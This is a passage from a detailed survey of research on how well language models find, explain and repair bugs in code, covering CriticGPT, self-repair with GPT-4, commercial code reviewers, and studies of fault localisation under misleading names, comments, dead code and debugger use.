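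Graders agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, but less well on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but less often when they had a description of the bug, as they did in these tests. Random disagreement pulls a preference rate towards 50%, so it can't explain CriticGPT's lead, though a shared preference for a certain style of critique could explain part of it.

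The human reviewers weren't the best available either. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores first to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. A reviewer who stopped after two comments may have been able to find more bugs.

The answers were also short. Those in the training data averaged between 313 and 396 tokens, little more than half a page by OpenAI's conversion. The critic never had to search several files, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread over many lines.

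In a more direct test of whether critiques help people judge code, those from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard contest problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to choose the right one without running either. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computation, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a working solution and the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw. This version of the critic also lacked the search.

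### When GPT-4 diagnosed its own programs

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, judged diagnoses by whether they led to a working repair. A model wrote a program from a problem description, and the researchers ran tests on it. If any failed, the model received the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. The message reported either a crash or an input and the wrong output it produced, so the model wasn't finding bugs from the code alone.

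Trying to repair a program uses computation that could go into writing a fresh one. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 did 5% better by writing ten programs and repairing each once than by writing 20 fresh programs. When it wrote only two programs and tried to repair each ten times, it did 3% worse than when it used the same total number of attempts to write fresh programs. Repair worked better when GPT-4 started from more programs, probably because at least one was then likely to be close to correct.

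Olausson and colleagues tested whether poor diagnoses were limiting GPT-4's ability to repair its code. They asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of its failing programs, with two people assigned to each program. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

| Repairs that passed all tests | With GPT-4's explanation | With a human explanation |
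|---|---|---|
| Introductory problems | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview problems | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition problems | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All 40 programs | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Since GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both columns, the difference must come from the explanations. On a quick reading, the researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People also expressed uncertainty in seven explanations, while GPT-4 never did. People were somewhat more likely to suggest a different overall approach, and GPT-4 more often proposed a small edit.

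The gap appears to widen with difficulty, from about 1.5 times as many successful repairs to four times as many, though the percentages imply that only six programs came from each of the harder groups, compared with 28 introductory ones. The fourfold difference is 44 successful repairs versus 11 on the same six programs.

These results seem to contradict the success of CriticGPT, and even of ordinary ChatGPT, against human reviewers, probably in part because the tasks differ. GPT-4 had written every faulty program in this experiment itself, so it may have misread the problem both when writing the program and when explaining the failure. A bug inserted by a contractor involves no such misunderstanding. CriticGPT's graders also judged the critiques by reading them, whereas in this experiment a plausible but wrong explanation usually led to a failed repair. Olausson and colleagues didn't record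 how long people spent on each program, so the experiment can't show whether human help was worth the time.

### Reviewers since 2025

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use into GPT-5-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can search the whole project and run code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the same abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

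They also chose to let more bugs through in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves if so, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the extra cost of a false alarm, their rule is to comment only if

$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would take an hour to sort out later is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds 21%. A style problem that would take 5 minutes to sort out later isn't worth reporting even if it is certain to be real. Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms from an automatic checker during training, since no programmer has to read them.

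The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that Codex wrote by itself. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, and programmers often made the change with help from Codex, but these rates suggest that the reviewer was useful on both kinds of code.

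Model-written code may still be harder for GPT-5.1-Codex to review. Trębacz and colleagues limited the model's reasoning and measured the share of known bugs it found. That share was smaller in Codex's code than in human code, and it fell faster in Codex's code as they cut the reasoning. The writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, so they could miss the same bugs. This test would not reveal those bugs, because it included only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

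Anthropic reports much higher accuracy for its own reviewer, in which several agents search for bugs and then check the findings to remove false alarms. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives results from months of internal use. The reviewer reported problems in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but the false-alarm rate could be higher because an engineer may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also found that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool.

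Some open models still have trouble recognising that a bug has been fixed. *From Discussion to Execution* (2026) compared models as reviewers of generated data-science code. When the models assessed the code itself, Gemma 3's F1 score was 0.77 on buggy programs and 0.54 on corrected ones, while Qwen 3's was 0.78 and 0.50.

Jin and Chen propose a filter to catch such mistakes. When a model rejects a program and suggests a fix, the filter runs code to test the fix and check whether the rejection was justified, so a reviewer that uses it no longer relies on reading alone.

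## The same bug in rewritten code: does the model follow what the program does?

A model that finds a bug by following what the program does should find the bug again after someone renames a variable or adds a comment. Haroon, Gill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a very large scale in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* and concluded that models understand code only shallowly.

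The first version, from April 2025, covers nine models and about 575,000 tasks. A revision from March 2026 covers ten models and 750,013 tasks. The share of faults that models found in the original code but missed after a change is 81% in the first version and 78% in the revision. The breakdowns below, by type of fault and type of change, come from the first version.

### Two rounds of questions

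The researchers took 637 Python and 670 Java programs from public collections. The programs are at least 50 lines long and average about 250, and each has an English description. The researchers inserted four kinds of one-line faults: a loop limit that is off by one, a return statement in the wrong place, a swapped "and" and "or", and a swapped arithmetic operator. Each prompt contained the description, the code, and a request for the faulty line.

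A description doesn't always settle whether a line is wrong. For example, one fault changed a car's vertical movement by one unit in a driving simulation, and a short description might not cover that detail. The researchers therefore excluded any fault that none of the models found. They call this majority voting, although they kept a fault if even one model found it.

The first version tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and four smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and QwQ-32B). GPT-4o was the only OpenAI model. The table compares GPT-4o's first-round results with those of Claude, the strongest model on Java.

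| Faults localised before any rewriting | GPT-4o, Python | GPT-4o, Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Python | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced return | 75% | 36% | 83% | 71% |
| Swapped arithmetic operator | 68% | 15% | 86% | 73% |
| Off by one | 14% | 38% | 16% | 42% |
| Swapped "and" and "or" | 7% | 14% | 10% | 49% |

GPT-4o's 38% for off-by-one faults in Java probably means nine out of 24, since most of the models' scores in that row are multiples of 1/24.

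In the second round, each model was tested only on faults it had already located, now in rewritten programs. The rewrites added misleading variable names, misleading comments or dead code (code that never runs), or reordered the functions. The model under test wrote the misleading names, comments and dead code, and a tool inserted them while keeping track of the faulty line. Each question started a new conversation.

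### The N-Queens example

Haroon and colleagues illustrate the method with a well-known puzzle, which is to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two attack each other. Their program fills the board one column at a time. Before it places a queen, it checks the squares to the left in the same row and on both diagonals. The fault is in the check of the lower diagonal:

```
for i, j in zip(range(row, n, 1), range(col, -1, -1)):      # correct
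for i, j in zip(range(row, n-1, 1), range(col, -1, -1)):    # with the fault
```

The faulty loop stops before the bottom row, so the program can overlook a queen there. A 4 × 4 board has two solutions, but the faulty check also allows a third arrangement. It places queens in rows 2, 4, 3 and 1 of successive columns, even though the queens in the second and third columns attack each other.

GPT-4o explained the rules of the puzzle correctly and identified the faulty line. The researchers then renamed the main function from `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment that the function "checks how many queens are on the board". Given the same question and description again, GPT-4o identified a different line as faulty, `result.append(list())`.

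The researchers count this as a failure, but the second line also looks wrong. As printed, it saves an empty list instead of the arrangement the program has just completed. The printed program is abridged, so the full line may have been correct. But if GPT-4o saw the line as printed, the program contained two faults and both answers were right.

### How much the models lost

Averaged over the models, the share of faults that they found again was low after every kind of change.

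| Change to the program | Earlier successes found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 28.7% |
| Misleading comments | 24.6% |
| Misleading names and comments | 22.7% |
| Dead code | 18.5% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | 17% |
| Misleading names, comments and dead code | 15.8% |

Reordering the functions in Java programs caused models to miss 83% of the faults they had found before, even though it adds nothing to the program. That loss was not unusually high for Java. After a single change of any kind, models found only 14.8% of the Java faults again, compared with 43.0% of the Python faults.

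As the number of changes to the code rose from one to eight, the share of bugs found again fell gradually, to 6.7% in Java and 27.6% in Python.

### Losses that happen by chance

As in the repair experiment by De Koning and colleagues, retesting only the successes produces losses even if nobody changes the program, because some of those successes were lucky. If $q$ is a model's chance of finding a particular fault in one attempt, the share of earlier successes that it should find again in an unchanged program is

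$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = E[q] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{E[q]}$$

where the averages run over all the faults. A perfectly consistent model always finds a fault or never does, and this share is 100%. If every fault is equally hard, the variance is zero and the share is just the model's ordinary success rate. For GPT-4o on off-by-one faults in Python, that would mean losing 86% of its successes with no rewriting at all.

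Real models fall in between. Suppose a model always finds 10 faults out of 100 and finds each of the other 90 one time in ten. It would find about 19 faults in the first round. In a second round on the same programs, it would find about 11 of those 19 again, a loss of 43%.

The obvious control is to ask each model about the unchanged programs a second time. Haroon and colleagues don't report doing this, and they don't give the randomness setting. Even a setting of zero wouldn't rule out chance, because the models Xiao and colleagues tested at zero still changed their answers for most bugs.

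Judging by the study's figures, the missing control seems to matter. Each extra change lowered the share of bugs found again by about 1 percentage point in Java and 2 in Python. Extending those trends back to zero changes gives 16% for Java and 45% for Python, while a consistent model would score 100%. This estimate is rough because the first change may lower the share more than later ones do, but a large loss could have nothing to do with the rewriting.

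When misleading names and misleading comments were combined, the models still found 22.7% of the faults, almost as many as with misleading comments alone. If the two changes caused independent losses, the models would have found only about 7% (28.7% of 24.6%). This also suggests that the models find some faults reliably and miss many of the others after any change. Chance would produce that pattern, but so would a model that recognises a public program from its training data and fails to recognise it after any edit.

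Chance probably doesn't explain all of the failures. According to the formula, if the programs hadn't changed, the share of faults found again would be at least as high as the ordinary success rate. In the first version, models localised 26% of the faults in the first round but found only 19% of those again after the rewriting. The 26% is slightly too high because it leaves out the faults that no model found, but the gap suggests that the rewriting made some faults harder to find.

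Output-prediction tests by Lam and colleagues give a better idea of how much rewriting the code affects the model's answers. They compared unchanged programs with rewritten versions, counted every program whether or not the model had been right before, and asked each question three times. The table shows GPT-4o's direct answers.

| GPT-4o's correct predictions | CRUXEval (function named `f`) | Human-written programs |
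|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71% | 65% |
| Generic names | 69% | 55% |
| Useless code | 62% | 61% |
| Misleading comments | 61% | 46% |
| Misleading print statements | 59% | 49% |

GPT-4o kept between 71% and 96% of its accuracy, depending on the change and the programs. These programs are much shorter than those Haroon and colleagues used, and predicting an output is a different task from finding a fault. Still, the experiment shows that misleading text does lower GPT-4o's accuracy, and that the loss can be far smaller than 78% when measured against a proper baseline. Daxerer and colleagues also used matched programs, and the losses they measured in fault localisation with the models of October 2026 were much smaller still.

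### Why early faults are easier

In the 2026 revision, 56% of the faults that models localised were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last. Haroon and colleagues conclude that models understand the beginning of a program better than the end.

Some of this difference may come from miscounted lines, the problem that led Xu and colleagues to number the lines in their prompts. Haroon and colleagues also graded answers by line number, and counting errors add up over the length of a program. QwQ-32B sometimes gave line numbers beyond the end of the program. Miscounting is a simpler explanation for this than overthinking, which the researchers blamed.

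The models' success also depended on the kind of fault. They were especially good at finding misplaced return statements near the start of a function. A return there stops everything after it from running, which is more conspicuous than skipping only the last few lines.

*Order Matters!* (2024) gives better evidence of a bias towards early code. It changed only the order in which GPT-4o mini saw the methods of Defects4J projects. With the faulty methods at the top of the list, the model ranked a faulty method first for 57.4% of the bugs. In a less favourable order, that fell to 26.1%. Mistakes in counting lines can't explain the drop, because the model had to name a method.

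Position bias also affects the retests. Most of the faults that qualified for the second round were near the top of their programs, so reordering the functions would tend to move them down, where models do worse. Comments and dead code added above a fault also push it down. Models may therefore have missed some faults in the second round because the faults had moved, whether or not the added text misled the models.

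### When a comment counts as evidence

Programmers write comments to explain what the code should do, so a comment that contradicts the code may mean the code is wrong. Researchers have built tools to look for such contradictions. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) cites one called iComment, whose paper is titled "Bugs or bad comments?".

One of the misleading comments in the study by Haroon and colleagues described a grid-based game as filling each cell with a unique, random value. The seeded fault was a loop that left out the last row. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the wrong line after the researchers added the comment. If the program didn't do what the comment described, a careful reader could reasonably have reported that as the bug, unless the main description ruled it out.

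This excuse doesn't cover every comment. Another comment in the study was "Summon ancient dragons", which no one would take as a specification for ordinary code. The models also had a description of the whole program, and a good reader should trust that over a stray comment that conflicts with it.

Dead code is harder to defend than comments as evidence of what the programmer intended, and it caused larger losses. But a programmer who knows there is a bug might suspect a block that can never run, since unreachable code is often a sign of a mistake. In the car simulation mentioned earlier, the added block defined a function for checking sensor values, and Phi-4 then gave the wrong line. A reviewer could sensibly ask why that block was there, but the block would still be the wrong answer to a question about incorrect output.

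### What people do with misleading names

Haroon and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how many faults a programmer would find in the original programs but miss in the rewritten ones. But misleading names do cause people trouble. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment with six real functions from utility libraries, in which some of the original names were worse for readers than consecutive letters of the alphabet. Fakhoury and colleagues tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 25 students looking for bugs, and found that inconsistent wording in the code significantly increased their mental effort.

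Misleading names may reduce accuracy less in people than in models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with 50 computer science undergraduates who predicted the output of short functions. Misleading names lowered the students' overall accuracy from 40.5% to 38.0%. The same change lowered the accuracy of the two best models, both small, by about 11 or 12 percentage points, and the stronger one fell from 63.8% to 51.8%.

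With misleading names, the most experienced students improved from 40.5% to 55.6%, while beginners fell from 34.2% to 26.3%. Le and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that experts rely less on names. However, 55.6% equals five correct answers out of nine, so it may come from a very small number of answers.

Comments can mislead people as well. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers whether formal statements about a function's result were correct. Comments generally didn't make their judgements more accurate, and programmers were more confident with vague comments than with none.

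So being misled by a name or comment doesn't show that a reader can't follow code. People who can trace a program also use names to save effort, and make mistakes when the names are bad. But the human studies give no reason to expect a competent programmer to miss three quarters of the bugs they had already found when the code is rewritten.

### Shallow matching or distraction

Haroon and colleagues attribute the losses to a lack of understanding, arguing that models process code much like ordinary text and pick up on features unrelated to what the program does. The models may instead be able to follow the code but give too much weight to plausible, misleading clues. Tests with neutral names could help distinguish these explanations, because removing informative names should hurt a model that depends on them but not one that is only distracted by misleading names.

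Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested models on code with neutral names and with misleading ones. In one task, a model had to choose which of two descriptions matched a function. GPT-4o mini was right 99% of the time, both with the original names and with placeholders such as `var0`. When the names came from the function that the wrong description belonged to, it was right only 76% of the time. GPT-4o mini could evidently choose correctly from the code alone, but it often followed the names when they conflicted with the code. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern. The oldest, GPT-3.5, also lost accuracy with neutral names and was close to guessing with misleading ones.

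Changing names lowers accuracy more when the questions are harder. When GPT-4o mini had to decide whether a single description matched the code, neutral names lowered its accuracy from 88% to 80%, and misleading names lowered it to 68%. Names mattered little in a third task, working out the type of a variable (such as a number or a list) from nearby code, where GPT-4o mini scored 83% with the original name and 85% with a misleading one. Models seem to rely on names most when the code takes more work to interpret, as it would in a 250-line program.

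Other experiments support the shallow account more directly. Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the rules of a programming language and asked them to work out what programs do. Accuracy reached 90% under the usual rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the rules or made the programs more complex. A model following the supplied rules should handle the changes, though people also slip when a familiar symbol gets a new meaning.

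*When Names Disappear* (2025) found that models often still reasoned correctly through the individual steps of a program after its names had changed, yet their overall accuracy at predicting results fell. One explanation in the paper is that familiar names help a model recall a memorised program and its output. Removing those names would then lower the model's score without affecting its ability to trace code, which would mean that part of the original score came from recall.

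For fault localisation, knowing which lines a model wrongly picked would help to decide between these accounts. If a misleading clue distracts the model, those lines should cluster around the clue. In the N-Queens example, which isn't enough to settle the matter alone, GPT-4o picked a line that none of the changes had touched, although the new name `final_result` may have led it to `result`.

Training a model to reason at length also seems to help. *TREAT* (2025) found that misleading comments caused the largest performance drop of the changes it tested (20%), but that the drop was markedly smaller for reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lam and colleagues found much the same, and their reasoning models used two to three times as many tokens when the text contradicted the code. That fits the distraction account, since a model that spends longer on a contradiction and then gets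 the right answer must have been able to follow the code. But longer reasoning didn't always help. When given misleading hints about the result, QwQ-32B sometimes produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens.

In the first version of the study by Haroon and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning and coding models did worst. But the only model they describe there as having strong reasoning was QwQ-32B, and the dedicated coding model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, so the comparison reflects size and the particular models as much as training. The 2026 revision adds that newer versions of the models gained only 1% to 2%. Other tests show much larger improvements between generations, so vague descriptions, miscounted lines and retests without a control may be lowering the scores of both strong and weak models.

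## Seeded faults in LeetCode programs, with and without a debugger

In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues ran a fairer test of rewriting by comparing every faulty program with its rewritten version, whether or not the model found the fault the first time. They also let the models run the code in some tests, so their results show how much a model misses by only reading.

The researchers tested three models. Qwen 3.8 is an open model with 27 billion parameters, which they ran on their own server. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes Sol as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, the company's best model at the time, for a fifth of the price, and Luna as a fast model for everyday work. The researchers did not test Astra.

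### How the researchers checked each faulty program

LeetCode is a website of programming exercises that many people use to practise for job interviews. Daxerer and colleagues picked 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard exercises, each with a description, a correct Python solution and a set of tests. They tried to make five faulty versions of each solution by editing one expression on one line.

| Type of fault | What the edit does | Faulty programs |
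|---|---|---|
| Off by one | Changes a number by one | 125 |
| Wrong arithmetic | Replaces an arithmetic operator | 104 |
| Wrong logic | Swaps "and" and "or", changes a comparison, flips true and false, or adds or removes a negation | 108 |
| Wrong variable | Uses a different variable | 132 |
| Fixed return value | Returns a constant, such as 0, instead of the result | 141 |

They kept a fault only if it made at least one test fail, and ended up with 610 faults in 144 solutions. One of these solutions works out the largest profit from buying a share and selling it later:

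```
ans, mi = 0, inf
for v in prices:
    ans = max(ans, v - mi)      # correct
    ans = max(ans, v + mi)      # with the fault
    mi = min(mi, v)
```

Here `mi` is the lowest price so far. It starts at infinity, so the faulty line makes the profit infinite on the first day.

The researchers rewrote every faulty program in five ways. Renaming replaced variable names with single letters. Another version disguised values, for example by writing 0 as `7 - 7`, and split expressions into several steps. The control-flow version replaced `for` loops with a longer equivalent and put double negations into conditions. A fourth added distractors, which were code that never runs, conditions that are always true, and comments such as "WARNING: do not modify". A combined version chained 14 of these steps and also moved blocks of code into new functions.

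A rewriting could accidentally repair the fault or introduce another one, so the researchers also applied each rewriting to the correct solution. They accepted the result only if the rewritten correct solution still passed every test, the rewritten faulty program failed at exactly the same point as before, and restoring the original expression made the faulty program pass. The exercises have a median of 99 checks each, and 3,022 of the 3,050 rewritten programs met all three conditions.

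The original faulty programs were short, with median lengths of 12 to 14 lines across the five types of fault. Adding the distractors made a typical program five times as long, at about 70 lines in the combined version.

### What the models found by reading

In the code-only setting, the model received the description and the numbered code, with instructions to identify the line most likely to be affected by the one injected bug. In a second setting, the model could also run the program or use a debugger, and in a third it was instructed to do so. Each model tried every program twice in each setting, for a total of 65,376 runs.

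| Faults localised | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen 3.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs, code only | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Rewritten programs, code only | 96.7% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Rewritten programs, tools optional | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Rewritten programs, tools encouraged | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Luna and Qwen missed off-by-one and wrong-logic faults most often. In the original programs, Luna found 96.4% of the off-by-one faults and 97.7% of the wrong-logic ones, and Qwen found 97.2% of each. Rewriting the programs lowered Luna's rates to 93.8% and 94.9%. In many of these cases, as with the `>=` in the counting function, the faulty line looks ordinary and gives a wrong result only for certain inputs.

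These scores depend on a sensible but lenient grading rule. In 47% of the rewritten programs, the rewriting had split the faulty statement over several lines. The profit calculation, for example, became:

```
_frag_1 = (v + mi)
_frag_2 = max(ans, _frag_1)
ans = _frag_2
```

The researchers accepted any of the three lines. If they had accepted only the first, which contains the wrong operator, Luna would have scored 89.4% on rewritten programs, and rewriting would have lowered its score by 8.8 percentage points instead of 1.5. With help from a language model, the researchers checked 135 of the answers that named one of the other two lines, and in 133 the explanation correctly described the seeded fault. Accepting only the first line would therefore have counted many correct diagnoses as failures.

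### Why double negation misled the models

Only the two rewrites that changed loops and conditions clearly lowered accuracy. Luna's accuracy fell by 2.1 points and Qwen's by 2.4 on the control-flow version, and by 3.8 and 2.1 points respectively on the combined version. Renaming left only 40% of the original four-token sequences intact, and the distractors added a lot of useless code, but neither lowered any model's score by more than a point, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

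In the counting function, a double negation would turn the condition `x > 0` into something like `not (not (x > 0))`, which means the same thing. Daxerer and colleagues looked at each model's wrong answers on faults it had found both times in the original program. Luna named a doubly negated condition as the fault in 71% of these answers and Qwen in 68%, although such conditions make up less than 8% of the lines.

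The researchers explain this by noting that some of the seeded faults do add or remove a negation. When a bug is known to have been injected, it is reasonable to suspect a condition that no programmer would normally write, just as one might suspect a block of dead code. The results with tools support this explanation. Running the program shows that the odd condition gives the right value, and when encouraged to use tools, the two models found 65% to 79% of the faults they had missed in these two versions.

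Luna had missed fewer than 4% of the faults at least once in the original program, but those faults accounted for about a fifth of its wrong answers on these two versions, so rewriting didn't cause every error.

### Why the loss is so much smaller than 78%

The 78% loss comes from *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the larger study. Daxerer and colleagues suggest that their results differ because the earlier study retested only faults that a model had already found, used programs averaging 250 lines, and tested mostly older models.

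Retesting only the successes matters much more for a model that is often wrong than for one that is nearly always right. By the formula in the previous section, Luna should again find at least 98% of the faults it found earlier if the programs are unchanged. The models in the revised study could lose a much larger share by chance, since even the strongest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found only 32% to 59% of the Python faults before any rewriting, depending on the type of fault.

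Luna missed 3.3% of the faults in the rewritten programs, so by the earlier study's measure it lost at most about 3.4% of its earlier successes. The choice of cases therefore can't explain the whole contrast. The older models were also much worse at finding the faults in the first place.

Program length is one likely reason for the difference. Padding a short program to 70 lines did little harm here, but following 250 lines of working code is harder than skipping 55 lines of padding. LeetCode descriptions are also unusually exact and include examples, and Daxerer and colleagues numbered the lines, which prevents counting mistakes. Testing the 2026 models on the 250-line programs would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

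Haroon and colleagues also rewrote programs differently, using misleading names and comments, while the LeetCode programs had single-letter names and generic warnings. The LeetCode results therefore don't show whether Sol or Luna would ignore a plainly false comment.

### What running the program added

A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line, then executes it step by step and shows the value of each variable. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bug for which this is useful. A program downloads a table of data, looks up the column `Price` and crashes. The agent pauses the program at that line, prints the column names and finds that the right one is `prix`. Reading the code could not have revealed this, because the name is in the data.

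LeetCode exercises contain no hidden data of this kind. A good reader can work out everything from the description and the code, so running the program can only help them correct mistakes in their reasoning. Daxerer and colleagues also withheld the tests, so the models had to choose their own inputs.

When the prompt told them to use the tools, Luna found 2.1 percentage points more of the faults in rewritten programs and Qwen found 1.3 points more. These gains removed over 60% of their remaining errors and returned both models to about their level on the original programs. On the originals, Luna gained 0.7 points and Qwen 0.3, though Qwen's gain could be chance. Sol had almost no errors left to remove.

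These gains took a lot of computation. The table gives averages for the rewritten programs, with Qwen's cost estimated from a provider's list prices.

| Per run, unless stated | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen 3.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, code only | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,700 |
| Tokens, tools optional | 3,300 | 38,300 | 4,900 |
| Tokens, tools encouraged | 55,000 | 73,500 | 32,200 |
| Seconds, code only | 7.5 | 66.4 | 5.2 |
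| Seconds, tools encouraged | 47.0 | 350.4 | 39.9 |
| Cost of 1,000 runs, code only | $0.32 | $7.65 | $3.41 |
| Cost of 1,000 runs, tools optional | $0.38 | $18.92 | $5.30 |
| Cost of 1,000 runs, tools encouraged | $1.60 | $26.06 | $13.98 |

When encouraged to use the tools, the models used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. The cost was only three to five times as high, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed in the same conversation.

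In 1,000 runs, using a debugger helped Luna find about 21 more faults for an extra $1.28, or 6 cents each, and helped Qwen find 13 more for about $18, or $1.42 each. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a programmer's time. But Sol was faster and more accurate just reading the code than Luna or Qwen was with a debugger, so switching to a better model was usually the simpler improvement. Luna with a debugger still cost less than half as much as Sol without one. GPT-4 cost 6.7 cents per program in the test by Xu and colleagues, about 20 times as much as Sol and 200 times as much as Luna when they only read the code.

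### Running the program or stepping through it

When the debugger was optional, the models rarely used it. On rewritten programs, Luna and Sol used it in 0.3% and 0.2% of runs, and Qwen in 6.2%. Sol and Qwen nearly always wrote a short script that called the function with a few inputs and printed the results. Luna used no tool in 88% of its runs.

With optional tools, Qwen still got its whole gain of 1.3 points, and Luna got 1.5 of its 2.1 points for about 6 cents more per 1,000 runs. Almost half of Luna's gain came from runs in which it used no tool. Luna may have run scripts when its confidence was low and answered directly when it was high, which would make the direct answers more accurate than average. If so, this breakdown understates how much the scripts helped.

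How often a model used tools had little to do with how much it needed them. Sol ran a script in 98% of its runs on rewritten programs, although it was right 99.9% of the time without one. Most scripts also left the model to judge whether the output was correct. Only 1% of Sol's scripts and 26% of Qwen's compared the output with the right answer, even though every description included examples.

Stepping through code in a debugger is inefficient for a language model because the model has to produce a new response after every command. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to find a bug in the astronomy library Astropy with Python's standard debugger, but gave up on the debugger after 29 exchanges without clear progress.

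The researchers' alternative records a whole function call at once, including its inputs, the lines it executed, every change to a variable and the value it returned. In the Astropy example, the record shows correct data going into a function called `_cstack` and a wrong table coming out, because the function had filled part of the table with ones instead of copying the values. Adding this tool to two existing repair agents raised the number of tasks they completed by 6.2% to 18.5%. So information from running the code can still help in a real project, if the model gets it in large enough pieces.

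Stronger models may also have less need to run code when repairing bugs. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues gave coding agents repair tasks from SWE-bench and either let them run code freely or forbade it. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex used GPT-5.2.

| Tasks repaired, of 100 | Running code forbidden | Running code allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Lite | 63 | 64 |
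| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, SWE-bench Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 75 |

When banned from running code, the agents solved 1.25 fewer tasks per hundred on average, which is not a significant difference, and Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens. Both agents still edited at least one of the right files in over 95% of cases, though that is a much easier standard than naming the faulty line.

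At first the ban relied on an instruction and on leaving out software that the projects need, so Claude Code still obtained a useful test result about 0.4 times per task. When the researchers blocked the test commands on SWE-bench Verified, it repaired 63 tasks instead of 67. With only 100 tasks, each comparison could easily miss a real loss of several percentage points.

Running code may have helped so little because the agents chose poor tests. In 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failures, the repair had passed the agent's own checks before it failed the official ones.

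### Where the near-perfect scores stop

The LeetCode exercises are public, and all date from before July 2024. They come from the part of a dataset that its developers intended for training code models. Sol, Luna and Qwen were therefore probably trained on many of the solutions, and a model that has memorized the correct version can find a fault by comparing the program with it. Rewriting the code doesn't prevent this, because the description still identifies the exercise.

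The models were also told that every program contained exactly one fault, so Sol's score of 99.9% doesn't measure how often it would report a bug in working code. The faults are reasonably realistic but narrow. Four of the five types match patterns that account for a quarter of 73,013 single-statement bugs collected from Python projects, and none of the faults involves missing code or spans several lines.

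*SEMLOC* (2026) tested four models, including the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, on 809 real bugs from 750 Python projects, in functions averaging 36 lines. Given only the function, Qwen ranked the faulty line first for 44% of the bugs, compared with nearly 99% on the original LeetCode programs. The real bugs account for only part of that gap, because Qwen also had no description of what the function was for and ran with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5.5, the best of the four, reached 65%.

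These bugs should have been fairly easy to recognise from the code, because the researchers had used another model to remove any where a reader couldn't infer the correct behaviour. Faulty conditions were again the hardest to find. When the fix made a condition broader or narrower, the four models found the faulty line from code alone only 22% to 25% of the time.

### SemLoc: turning guesses into checks

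Yang and colleagues built SemLoc to find out whether a model's explanation of a bug is right. Their example is softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities:

```
m = max(xs)
shifted = [x + m for x in xs]      # should be x - m
exps = [exp(y) for y in shifted]
s = sum(exps)
return [e / s for e in exps]
```

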